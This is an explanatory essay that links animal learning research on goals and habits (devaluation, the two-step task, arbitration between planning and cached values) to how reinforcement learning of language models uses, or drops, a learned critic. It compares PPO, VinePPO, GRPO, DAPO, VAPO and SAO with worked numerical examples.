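In Sutton and Barto's maze, the four goal boxes hold rewards of 0, 4, 2 and 3 from left to right, and a well-trained rat turns left and then right to collect the 4. A rat with cached values remembers a number for each turn at each fork and takes the turn with the higher number. With a discount factor of 0.9, the numbers at the first fork are 3.6 for left and 2.7 for right. A rat with a cached policy has only learned to go left at the first fork and right at the next, without comparing values. A rat that plans knows where each turn leads and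 what each box contains, so it can work out the reward at the end of every path before it moves. Planning is called model-based control because it needs a model of the maze, while cached values and cached policies are model-free.

Suppose the experimenter cuts the reward of 4 to 1 and puts the rat directly into that box, so that it finds the smaller reward without running the maze. A rat that plans will turn right on its next run, because the best path on the left is now worth 1 and the best on the right is worth 3. A rat with stored values or a cached policy will still turn left, because it has no stored link between the first turn and the contents of the box.

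The model-free rats have to relearn by running the maze. If the rat with stored values has a learning rate of 0.5 and always takes the turn with the higher value, it repeats the old path three times. The first run lowers the second turn's value from 4 to 2.5 but leaves the first turn's at 3.6. The next two runs lower the first turn's value to 2.925 and then 2.25. This is below the 2.7 for turning right, so the rat turns right on the fourth run.

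A cached policy can take much longer to change, as it did for the agent that kept choosing an unrewarded action 99% of the time. With the same starting probability and learning rate, the rat with a cached policy needs more than 300 runs on average before it turns right half the time. It takes this long because it has no estimate of the right turn's value, unlike the rat with stored values.

### Devaluing the outcome

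In 1981, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson applied this logic to real rats. They trained the rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then they withdrew the lever, gave the rats free pellets, and injected some of the rats with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. By the third such session, the injected rats would not eat the pellets. The next day the experimenters put the lever back but disconnected it from the dispenser. The injected rats pressed less than the others from the start, although they had never felt sick after pressing.

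Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation. They call behaviour goal-directed if it changes with the worth of its outcome and a habit if it does not. The test has to take place without pellets, because a rat that received a disgusting pellet after every press could lower a stored value by ordinary learning.

Adams then compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. Devaluation greatly reduced pressing in the rats with less training but had little effect on those with more. Psychologists usually interpret this to mean that the rats planned at first and that practice turned the pressing into a habit, although not all accept that rats plan.

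*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes an experiment in which an outcome became more valuable. Thirsty rats learned to press a lever for either plain water or salty water. When the experimenters later deprived them of salt, the rats trained with salty water pressed more, even though the lever no longer delivered any liquid. The rats must have learned what the lever produced as well as how good it had been, because a single stored value would not record that the water was salty.

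When a rat keeps pressing after devaluation, the test cannot distinguish between the two model-free explanations, a stored value for the press and a mere tendency to press. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) add in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* that the test cannot show whether an animal persists because its habits are strong or because its planning is weak.

### The two-step task

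In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task in which planning and model-free learning affect choices differently from one trial to the next. Seventeen people each completed about 200 trials. Each trial began with a choice between two symbols. One symbol led to, say, a green screen 70% of the time and a yellow screen otherwise. The other symbol had the opposite probabilities. On either screen, people chose again between two options, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drifted slowly, so people had to keep learning.

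Suppose a person picks the symbol that usually leads to the green screen, but gets the yellow screen and wins money there. Model-free learning makes the person more likely to pick that symbol again, because money followed it. A person who plans will realize that the yellow screen is now more attractive and pick the other symbol, which usually leads to it.

| Previous trial | Model-free learning from the final reward | Planning |
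|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeat the first choice | Repeat |
| Common transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeat | Switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

The participants' choices fitted a mixture of model-free and planned values. Reward made people more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. In a model that combined them, the median weight was 61% on the model-free values and 39% on the planned ones.

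The fitted model also estimates how much conditioned reinforcement contributed. Let Q₁ be the stored value of the first choice, Q₂ the stored value of the second choice and r the money. Reaching the second stage produces an error of Q₂ − Q₁, and the outcome produces an error of r − Q₂. The model-free system adjusts the first choice in proportion to

(Q₂ − Q₁) + λ(r − Q₂) = (1 − λ)Q₂ + λr − Q₁

Here λ has the same role as in generalized advantage estimation. The median estimate was 0.57, so 43% of the credit for the first choice came from the stored value of the second. If Q₁ is 0.2, Q₂ is 0.6 and the person wins nothing, the total is 0.43 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.058. The first choice becomes slightly stronger because it led to an option with a high stored value, even though no reward followed.

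Versions of the model that used only the stored value or only the money fitted the choices less well overall. This is some of the most direct evidence that conditioned reinforcement affects human choice, although it comes from a small group of people and depends on the model being roughly right.

Brain scans of the same people suggested that planning and model-free learning are not fully separate. Activity in the ventral striatum, where the actor-critic theory places the critic, reflected values computed by planning as well as stored ones. This may be because planning helps train the stored values.

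Gillan and colleagues tested whether the two-step task and devaluation measure the same thing. Ninety people played two versions of the two-step task online, one for gold coins and one for silver. The researchers then told them that the container for one kind of coin was full, which made further coins of that kind worthless, although each choice still cost a cent. People who had planned more in the task stopped responding for the worthless coins more readily (P = 0.003). The strength of their model-free learning did not predict whether they stopped (P = 0.94). People who fail a devaluation test may therefore plan less than others without having stronger stored values.

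### Rules for dividing control

An animal that can both plan and use stored values needs some way to decide between them when they disagree. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that it uses whichever estimate is less uncertain:

Q(s, a) = Q_plan(s, a) if Var_plan < Var_cache, and Q_cache(s, a) otherwise

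Each variance measures the uncertainty in a system's estimate of the action's true value. Early in training, planning gives the less uncertain estimate because a planner can apply a new fact to every earlier step at once, while stored values pass back one step at a time. Stored values improve with practice, but planning keeps an extra source of error because the search relies on approximations, and this error grows with every step of the search. If, after long training, planning has a variance of 0.004 from limited experience and 0.003 from the search, stored values control the choice once their variance falls below the total of 0.007.

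This rule explains why Adams's rats formed a habit after long training. It also explains why rats that have learned two actions for two different foods remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Their experience is spread over more actions, so the stored values stay uncertain for longer. Entering the food compartment, the last action before eating, also seems to stay more sensitive than pressing the lever, though the evidence for this is weaker. The rule predicts this difference because entering the compartment needs less search. Daw, Niv and Dayan's simulations reproduced the direction of all these effects, but not their size.

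Tracking full variances is itself demanding. In 2014, Sang Wan Lee, Shinsuke Shimojo and John O'Doherty proposed a cheaper rule based on each system's recent prediction errors. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* gives a simple form of it, in which each system keeps a running average, Ω, of the size of its errors and calculates its reliability, χ, from that average:

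Ω ← Ω + η(|δ| − Ω)

χ = (δ_max − Ω) / δ_max

Here η is a learning rate and δ_max is the largest possible error. The error δ is the reward prediction error for stored values and the state prediction error for planning. The state prediction error is 1 minus the probability that the planner assigned to the state that followed. In the two-step task, a planner with the correct transition probabilities has an error of 0.3 after a common transition and 0.7 after a rare one.

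Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, set out how reliability changes the balance in Lee's model. If P is the weight on planning, then

dP/dt = m(1 − P) − nP

where m is the rate of switching towards planning and n the rate of switching away from it. The more reliable the stored values are, the smaller m is, and the more reliable planning is, the smaller n is. In a stable environment, P settles at m/(m + n), so rates of 0.3 and 0.1 would give planning a weight of 75%. The agent then chooses by a weighted average of the two values, P × Q_plan + (1 − P) × Q_cache.

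The two rules can disagree when outcomes are random. Suppose an action yields a reward of 1 or 0 with equal chance, and an animal has correctly learned that the action is worth 0.5. The animal's uncertainty about the value is then close to zero, so under Daw, Niv and Dayan's rule it can rely on the stored value. But every outcome still produces an error of 0.5. If the largest possible error is 1, reliability stays at 0.5 under the computationally simpler rule, which counts errors caused by chance as evidence that the stored value is poor.

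Kim and colleagues tested 24 people on a task with either predictable or random transitions, and with two or four options at the second stage. People planned more when there were four options, but relied more on stored values when there were four options and random transitions. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based and model-free pain avoidance learning*, found a similar mixture of planning and stored values in 15 people trying to avoid electric shocks. These participants switched between the two more readily than people in the earlier study who were working for money.

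These rules leave out the cost of planning, which takes time and effort. In 2011, Mehdi Keramati, Amir Dezfouli and Payam Piray proposed that an animal should plan only if

G > R̄τ

where G is the expected gain from a better decision, τ is the time that planning takes, and R̄ is the average reward per second. Suppose that the rat in the maze thinks there is a 10% chance that its usual turn is wrong, and that correcting it would gain 1.8. The expected gain is 0.18. If planning takes two seconds and the rat normally earns 0.05 per second, the cost is 0.1 and planning is worthwhile. If the rat earns 0.2 per second, the cost is 0.4 and it should follow its habit.

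In *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017), Wouter Kool and colleagues tested whether people weigh the benefits of planning against the effort it takes. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* had shown that planning does not improve performance on the original two-step task, so Kool and colleagues also used a new version in which it does. Higher stakes made people plan more in the new version but not in the original, as expected if they weigh benefits against effort. This account less easily explains why people plan in the original task at all, unless they don't realize that planning has no benefit there.

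### Habits without stored values

These rules assume that habits depend on stored values. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig challenged this assumption in 2019 by proposing that an action becomes habitual simply because an animal repeats it. Each time the animal takes action a in state s, the strength of that habit moves towards 1:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + η(1 − H(s, a))

The strengths of the other actions in that state move towards 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, ten repetitions raise a habit's strength from 0.5 to 0.83, whether or not any reward follows. Reward affects habit strength only indirectly, by leading the planner to keep choosing the action. On this account, Adams's overtrained rats pressed for pellets they no longer wanted because they had pressed so often before. The dopamine signal that Greenstreet and colleagues recorded in the tail of the striatum could support this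 kind of learning.

In the original two-step experiment, people tended to repeat their previous first-stage choice whatever its outcome. Brands, Mathar and Peters (2025), in *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration*, reanalysed two-step data from 39 men in a laboratory study and 100 people tested online. In both datasets, the best-fitting model included a tendency to repeat choices from several trials back, regardless of reward. But the main models they compared also included stored action values, so the result supports adding repetition to those values and does not show that repetition can replace them.

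Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine proposed instead that practice joins single actions into sequences. Someone tying a shoelace decides to tie it and then carries out the steps without deciding on each one. The planner gives a value to the whole sequence, but its steps have no values of their own.

Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, explain how choosing whole action sequences could look like model-free learning in the two-step task. Suppose a person chooses the sequence "left symbol, then left option", reaches the unexpected screen and wins. If she notices only that the sequence ended in money, she will value that sequence more highly and pick the left symbol again, as a model-free learner would.

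This works only if she treats all wins as the same outcome, whichever screen they came from. Morris and Cushman therefore replaced the win or loss with rewards from −5 to 5, to encourage people to remember how much each option on each screen was worth. A person who plans with sequences should then switch to the symbol that usually leads to the better screen. In two experiments, people's choices still showed the model-free pattern, along with evidence of action sequences, so sequences do not seem to explain all apparently model-free behaviour.

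### Attempts to create habits in people

If practice turns planned actions into habits, people should become less sensitive to devaluation after long training, as rats do. A 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues found this effect in people who pressed keys for snacks. After eating their fill of one snack, those who had practised over three days were more likely to keep pressing for it than those who had practised for one day.

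de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, then reported five failures to produce habits by extra training. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists. Some had six training trials and others had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and recorded whether the students still pressed the pedal for that side. More training did not make them more likely to do so. A similar task with loud noises, a task with instructed devaluation and two attempts to repeat the 2009 experiment also failed.

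Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023) had more success in a later study, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*. They gave 133 people a phone game in which players could search for gold worth real money whenever they liked, at a small cost per search. On either the third or the tenth day, the game announced that the warehouse was full, so any more gold collected that day would be worthless.

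Estimates from the statistical model imply that visits to the game fell by about 88% in the group that underwent devaluation on day three, and by 77% and 72% in the two groups that underwent it on day ten. Longer training therefore made people less sensitive to devaluation, but even after ten days their behaviour was still mostly goal-directed. An index that Gera and colleagues calculated for each person showed no difference between short and long training (P = 0.87). Further analysis suggested that long training produced habits in some people but not others.

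The effort planning takes may explain part of the difficulty. Planning is easy in a laboratory task with two keys, and participants have little else to do. People using a phone during an ordinary day have more reason to save effort.

### Working for a cue after devaluation

The role of conditioned reinforcement differs between these theories. If an agent stores action values, the value of a cue is used to update the value of the action that produced it. A cached policy may also have been learned from a critic's values, but an observer cannot tell this from the finished habit. If habits form through repetition alone, cues do not act as reinforcers. If people choose whole sequences of actions, the cues within a sequence have no values of their own.

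A planner that searches all the way to the reward does not need a cue's stored value. However, Daw, Niv and Dayan suggest that an animal might search only part of the way and use stored values for the rest, as Arthur Samuel's checkers program did when it scored the positions at the end of its search. If a rat's search stopped at the click in Skinner's experiment, the click's stored value could make the rat choose the lever even if the click had not reinforced any earlier press.

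Devaluation can test some of these possibilities if the rat has to learn something new. Suppose a rat learns that a click predicts food, and the experimenter then makes the food repulsive. A new lever now produces only the click. If the rat plans all the way to the food, it has no reason to press. Repetition cannot explain a preference for this lever over another new one, since the rat has pressed neither before. But if the click has a stored value, the rat should press for it, at least until it learns that nothing good follows.

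Daw, Niv and Dayan cite an experiment in which animals learned a new response that produced a cue, even after the reward predicted by the cue had lost its value. This suggests that the brain stored at least the cue's value, which is difficult to explain if it caches only habits. The stored value might have reinforced the response directly, or the animals might have chosen the response by planning only one step ahead, to the cue, and using its stored value. Repeating the experiment in animals with lesions that prevent planning would distinguish these explanations. If those animals still learned the response, the cue's stored value must have reinforced it directly.

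## How language-model training came to drop the critic

Experimenters need devaluation tests and lesions to find out whether a stored value reinforces an animal's actions, but developers of language models can compare training with and without a critic. Developers trained early chat assistants with a critic, but since 2024 many have left it out. How much conditioned reinforcement this removed depends on how they had been using the critic.

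### The critic in training from human feedback

No simple program can check whether a chat assistant's answer is helpful. Developers therefore asked people to choose between answers and trained a reward model to predict their choices. The language model then wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and PPO adjusted the language model to raise the scores. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard template for teaching models to follow instructions.

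The reward model scored only finished answers, while PPO's critic had to predict the score at every token. The critic was a second network, usually about as large as the language model. According to *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025), developers often start the critic from a copy of the reward model. Otherwise they copy the language model and replace the part that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, the critic and its training data structures take 112 gigabytes of memory, doubling the total.

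Developers usually set γ to 1. Apart from a small penalty for moving away from the original model, the reward is zero at every token except the last. The TD error at an earlier token is then the change in the critic's estimate, V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). If an accurate critic's estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.8 over one line of a solution, the TD errors for that line's tokens add up to 0.5. With λ = 0.95, this rise would reinforce the line even if the attempt failed much later.

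### Checking the critic against fresh attempts

Researchers can test such a critic directly, because they can return to any state by giving the model the same unfinished text again. Kazemnejad and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on MATH, a set of competition problems. At each step of a solution, they had the model finish it 256 times and took the proportion of right answers as the step's true value. The standard error of that proportion is at most about 0.03.

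Early in training, few of the critic's estimates were within 0.05 of the true value, but the proportion rose gradually to 65%. The critic often rated hopeless solutions as promising, and vice versa. Its errors grew towards the end of a solution, although the outcome should be easier to predict there. The researchers suggest that the critic had memorized early steps, which resemble the training data, and could not generalize to the more varied later ones.

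They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. A random guess would be right 20% of the time. The critic did about as well for most of training and improved only slightly.

The usual check on a critic is how much of the variance in returns its predictions explain. Here the figure was between 70% and 90%, so the check had not revealed the flaw. A critic that had learned mainly which problems are easy could have both the flaw and a high figure. Suppose that half the problems have a value of 0.9 and half a value of 0.1, and that a good or bad step changes the value by 0.05. A critic that recognizes only the problem is never wrong by more than 0.05, yet it cannot distinguish a good next step from a bad one. It would be a useful baseline but could not supply conditioned reinforcement.

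Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with sampling in a method called VinePPO. At each step of a solution, the model finishes the solution nine times, and VinePPO uses the average score as the value. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it. These estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time. That test favours VinePPO, because the researchers measured the true values in the same way with more completions. With nine completions, the standard error is 0.17 at a value of 0.5, so the high accuracy implies that many steps had values near 0 or 1.

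The training results are better evidence. VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO on both sets of problems and with both models. It also did better than methods that give every token in an answer the same credit. Although each update took longer, VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the smaller model and two-thirds with the larger. PPO and VinePPO differed only in their value estimates, so accurate credit for single steps seems to help.

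VinePPO has no learned value function, but a step can still reinforce the text that led to it, because the update uses the rise in expected score. Instead of storing this expectation in a learned function, the method measures it afresh each time by completing the text nine times from the same point. A rat cannot return to the same corridor nine times and finish the maze from there before learning from having entered it.

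### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

A critic's errors matter more in long answers. A model writing a chain of thought (its reasoning before the answer) may produce thousands of tokens before receiving a score. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that PPO with its usual settings failed on such tasks. Soon after training began, the model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) fell.

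The reward came from a program that checked the final answer and was unlikely to favour short ones, so the researchers looked for the cause in the critic. They had started it from a reward model, as was common practice. A reward model learns to score complete answers and tends to give unfinished text a low score. The critic's values therefore started too low and rose as the answer grew, regardless of how good the reasoning was. Yuan and colleagues found that this gave early tokens advantages that were too high.

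A simplified example shows how such a critic can favour short answers. Suppose the critic's estimate rises steadily from 0 to 0.5 over a 1,000-token solution, while the true probability of success is 0.5 throughout. If the model ends its answer halfway through, when the estimate is 0.25, and still succeeds half the time, the average advantage of stopping is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. If it carries on, each new token raises the estimate by 0.0005, and with λ = 0.95 these increases add up to an advantage of about 0.01. PPO would favour stopping even if doing so cut the probability of success to 0.3, since the advantage would still be 0.05.

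At λ = 1, the advantage of carrying on would also be 0.25, so the false preference for stopping would disappear, like the preference for the overvalued storeroom.

The critic also had difficulty correcting its estimates during training. With the usual settings, its training targets are weighted sums of TD errors like those the actor uses, so the direct weight of the final reward shrinks in the same way with distance from the end. At λ = 0.95, it is about 0.006 for a token 100 steps before the end and about 5 × 10⁻²³ at 1,000 steps. The critic was in effect learning the values of early tokens only from its own estimates for later tokens, so it had to correct the later values first.

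Yuan and colleagues point out that λ = 0.95 came from simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards accumulate along the way and make returns very noisy. A mathematics problem has one score at the end, so there is less need to reduce noise in the critic's targets. They trained the critic on complete returns from a fixed model before reinforcement learning began, and kept λ = 1 for its targets afterwards. The actor could still use λ = 0.95. This method, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), raised the AIME score from 5.6 to 49.0.

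This result suggests that a critic can still be useful when reasoning is long. Since the actor can keep λ = 0.95, a better-trained critic could support learning over thousands of tokens through conditioned reinforcement.

### Comparing attempts at the same problem

The Chinese company DeepSeek had already dropped the critic in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO takes its baseline from other attempts at the same question. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for the change. The critic uses a lot of memory and computation, and it is hard to train it to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on the company's best-known reasoning model, adds that an unfinished chain of thought is a poor guide to the final score because the model may later revise or contradict it.

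GRPO works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of G answers to one question. DeepSeek used 64 answers in the 2024 paper and 16 for R1.
2. A reward model or a checking program gives each answer i a score rᵢ.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Every token in answer i receives the same advantage, Aᵢ.
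5. The algorithm updates the policy with PPO's clipped objective and a separate penalty for moving away from a reference model.

Suppose that a model makes four attempts at a problem and only the first is right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The advantages are

(1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73 for the right answer

(0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58 for each wrong answer

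Every token in the first attempt becomes more likely, whether or not it helped. If the model dropped a minus sign early in that attempt and corrected it a page later, the mistake and the correction both receive +1.73. If one of the wrong attempts contained the best idea of all four but failed because of an arithmetic error, every token of that idea receives −0.58.

These errors in credit cancel out over many attempts. Suppose the model drops the minus sign in 20% of its attempts. It still gets the right answer in 5% of those and in 30% of the others, so its overall success rate is 25%. An accurate critic would lower its estimate from 0.25 to 0.05 as soon as the mistake appeared, giving an error of −0.2 every time. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, and with the average fixed at 0.25, GRPO gives the mistake +0.75 in 5% of cases and −0.25 in the rest. The average is again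 −0.2, but a single attempt gives only a noisy estimate of it.

GRPO therefore needs many attempts. DeepSeek trained a first version of the model, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and the reasoning was in the required format. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to check its work and try alternative approaches more often, though the reward covered neither behavior. For problems like these, a single reward per answer was enough to teach long reasoning.

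### Changes to the baseline and the scaling

GRPO includes each answer's own score in the average it subtracts from that score, although strictly speaking a baseline should not depend on the action. RLOO ("REINFORCE leave-one-out") avoids this by comparing each answer's score with the average of the others. In the example, the right answer receives 1 − 0 = 1 and each wrong answer receives 0 − 1/3 = −0.33. Before dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO gives 0.75 and −0.25, three-quarters of the RLOO values. With G answers, including an answer's own score in the average only multiplies the difference by (G − 1)/G.

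Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives a formula by Mroueh for scores of 0 and 1. If a proportion p of the answers are right, a right answer receives √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one receives −√(p/(1 − p)). In a group of sixteen answers, a right answer receives 1 if eight are right and 3.87 if it is the only one. The large weight helps when a rare success comes from a rare and useful line of reasoning, as in mathematics with open answers, but a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question would receive the same weight.

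*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, describes two widely used revisions of GRPO. One, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes the division by the standard deviation because that division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. It also removes a division by answer length. The 2024 version of GRPO spreads a fixed total across each answer's tokens. In the example, a token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens receives −0.0058, while one in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives only −0.00058. The model can therefore reduce the penalty on each token by writing longer wrong answers, while short right answers gain the most per token.

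The other revision is DAPO, developed at ByteDance. It averages over all the tokens in a group, so a token in a long answer counts as much as one in a short answer. It also discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, because all their advantages are zero. Such groups are common. For example, a model that solves a question 90% of the time gets all sixteen answers right in about 19% of groups.

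DAPO also raises PPO's upper clipping limit, which restricts how much a token's probability can grow in one round. With the usual limit of 20%, raising a token's probability from 0.01 brings no further gain past 0.012, so unusual choices stay rare and the model's answers can become nearly identical. Leaving out the critic does not by itself make training stable. In the original comparison, plain GRPO collapsed during training and scored far lower than DAPO (Verma, 2026, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*).

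| Method | Advantage of the right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| RLOO | 1 | −0.33 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| DAPO | 1.73 | −0.58 |

Within one group, the right answer's advantage is always three times the size of a wrong answer's, with the opposite sign. The revisions change the weight given to each question and to answers of different lengths, but none of them distinguishes a good step from a bad one in the same answer.

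### PPO with the critic as a baseline

*DeepSeekMath* describes PPO's value function as a baseline, and the average score of a group of answers can serve the same purpose. At λ = 0.95, though, the critic also reinforces earlier tokens. A comparison on MATH problems in *DeepSeek-R1* helps to separate these two roles. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ = 0.95 but came close to it with λ = 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline.

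The critic's value estimates seem to have done harm when they reinforced earlier tokens, but little when they served only as a baseline. The experiment used only one model and one kind of task. Changing λ also affects how the critic learns, so part of the improvement may have come from a better critic. The main practical argument for GRPO is then that it needs no second network and no search for the right λ.

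Other developers kept PPO and set λ to 1. Zhang and colleagues report that the Open-Reasoner-Zero project found training stable and robust with this setting. In Logic-RL, another project, PPO with λ = 1 was more accurate than GRPO on logic puzzles, though the result may not extend to mathematics or programming. Of the fifteen reproduction projects that Zhang and colleagues compared, five used PPO or a variant with a critic.

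Several of these projects started from the same model, Qwen2.5-32B, which allows a rough comparison.

| Method | How the actor uses a critic | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No critic | 47 |
| PPO with λ = 1 | As a baseline | 48 |
| VC-PPO | As a baseline and to reinforce earlier tokens | 49 |
| DAPO | No critic | 50 |

The differences are small, and the projects used different training problems and settings, so the table does not show which method is best. VAPO, a later method with a critic, scored 60. At this scale, a language model can evidently learn to solve hard problems with or without conditioned reinforcement.

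### What DeepSeek reports in 2026

DeepSeek, whose model weights anyone can download, still uses GRPO. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company first trained specialist models for areas such as mathematics and programming, using GRPO with settings close to those of its earlier work. It then used more than ten of these models as teachers for a single final model.

For this last stage, DeepSeek replaced reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks with on-policy distillation. The final model writes its own answers and learns to match the teachers' next-token probabilities at each point. It receives guidance at every token, but that guidance comes from the teachers' policies, not from a prediction of reward. The final model acquires what the specialists learned through GRPO as tendencies to choose certain tokens.

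*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a similar training sequence (imitation of examples, reinforcement learning, then distillation) and introduces no new algorithm. It attributes essentially all the improvement to larger and more varied sets of training tasks whose answers a program can check. These reports describe one company's practice, and other developers may train their models differently.

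### Reward without reinforcing states

Hull's two mechanisms were traces and conditioned reinforcement. GRPO with outcome rewards has only traces, and they do not fade. The computer keeps a complete record of each attempt, so GRPO can apply the final score to every token with equal weight. It does not favour recent actions as Hull's traces do, but like them it credits actions that made no difference.

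Shen and colleagues describe how ignoring any reward that came before an action is a standard way to make this kind of credit more precise. It does not help here because the only reward comes after the last token.

The group's average score estimates value only at the start of the answer. The algorithm uses it once, as a baseline, and discards it. No point within the answer has its own value estimate that could reinforce the steps leading to it.

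Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem it has never solved. One attempt reaches a point from which the model could often finish, but then it makes a mistake, and all four attempts score zero. With GRPO, all the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from the partial progress. A critic that recognized the promising position would produce a positive TD error on the way there. With a low enough λ, the model would become more likely to reach that position again, just as Skinner's rats learned to press for a click when the dispenser was empty.

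PPO with λ = 1 would not learn to repeat that progress either, because its critic is only a baseline. The important change for conditioned reinforcement was therefore the move from λ = 0.95 to λ = 1, which some developers made while keeping the critic.

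## Ways of giving credit to single steps again

Developers increasingly train language models as agents. An agent takes a turn, such as a web search or a command, reads the result and takes another. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores in which an attempt can take 50 turns and more than 20,000 tokens. The only score often comes at the end of an attempt.

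The longer the attempt, the less information its final score carries about any one turn. Suppose one option on a turn gives a 55% chance of success, the other gives 50%, and the model picks each half the time. Luck on the other turns makes the scores so variable that the model needs about 1,600 attempts before the expected difference is twice its standard error. An accurate critic would give the two options different estimates immediately.

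GRPO also compares every turn with the group's average score from the start of the task, so a turn taken in a nearly hopeless position has the same baseline as one taken just before success. In *FOCUS*, Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) trained agents to search documents, legal texts and software. Late in training, the GRPO agents made far fewer tool calls and often submitted an answer with relevant material still unread. The researchers suspect that giving credit to whole attempts makes this behavior easy to reinforce. If a hasty answer happens to be right, the decision to stop reading becomes more likely, along with every other step in the attempt.

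Researchers have tried to restore credit for single steps with better critics, comparisons between attempts, and separate models that score each step. Only some of these methods restore conditioned reinforcement, while the others still credit a step based on the reward that eventually followed it.

### VAPO and its λ

VC-PPO had shown that a critic can work on long reasoning if developers first train it on complete returns. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, extended that method at ByteDance. Their main addition makes the actor's λ depend on the length l of the answer:

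λ = 1 − 1/(αl), with α = 0.05

This gives a λ of 0.98 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. The aim was to let the final score reach early tokens directly, which it hardly does at a fixed λ of 0.95. With α = 0.05, it still hardly does. The score's direct share has already fallen to half 3.5% of the way back from the end, and at the first token it is about two billionths, whatever the answer's length. The learning signal for almost every token therefore comes mainly from the critic's values for later text, which is conditioned reinforcement.

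VAPO matched DAPO's score of 50 on AIME 2024 in 60% of the training steps and went on to reach 60. Yue and colleagues also removed its components one at a time:

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| VAPO | 60 |
| Without extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| Without the length-dependent λ | 45 |
| Without a separate λ of 1 for the critic's targets | 33 |
| Without training the critic in advance | 11 |
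| PPO with its usual settings | 5 |

The critic accounts for less than VAPO's full ten-point lead over DAPO. Unlike DAPO, VAPO also trains the model to imitate its own correct answers, and without this training the lead is four points. None of these versions sets the actor's λ to 1, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from conditioned reinforcement and how much from a better baseline.

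In *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO*, Shao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that a network may not estimate values accurately for unfamiliar lines of reasoning, and that bootstrapping can spread its errors. As the policy changes, the critic might also forget the values of rare but important steps. They consider the formula for λ a heuristic that may not suit other response lengths and problems. They report no experiments, so these are reasons for caution rather than evidence that VAPO fails.

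### A critic for agents

Training agents gives developers another reason to use a critic. GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group, and by then the policy may have changed. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, July 2026) describes SAO, which uses one attempt per task and trains on it as soon as it ends. A critic provides the comparison that would otherwise come from the rest of the group. Developers used SAO to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

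SAO leaves the text that a search or command returns out of the calculation, because the model does not write it. It compares the critic's estimate at the end of one action with the estimate at the start of the next. If a search returns the document that the agent needed, the estimate rises, and this rise reinforces the search. This is closer to Skinner's click than anything in a mathematics problem, because an outside event that is not itself a reward reinforces the action that produced it.

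SAO uses VAPO's formula with α = 1.5, so about half of the final score reaches the first token directly and the rest of the credit comes through the critic. A model trained with SAO solved 29.8% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 27.0% for one trained with a stabilized version of GRPO. VAPO collapsed after about 90 steps in this setting. Replacing the critic with a running average of each problem's recent scores cut accuracy on a set of hard mathematics problems from 74.8% to 55.3%. That change removes the critic both as a baseline and as a source of conditioned reinforcement.

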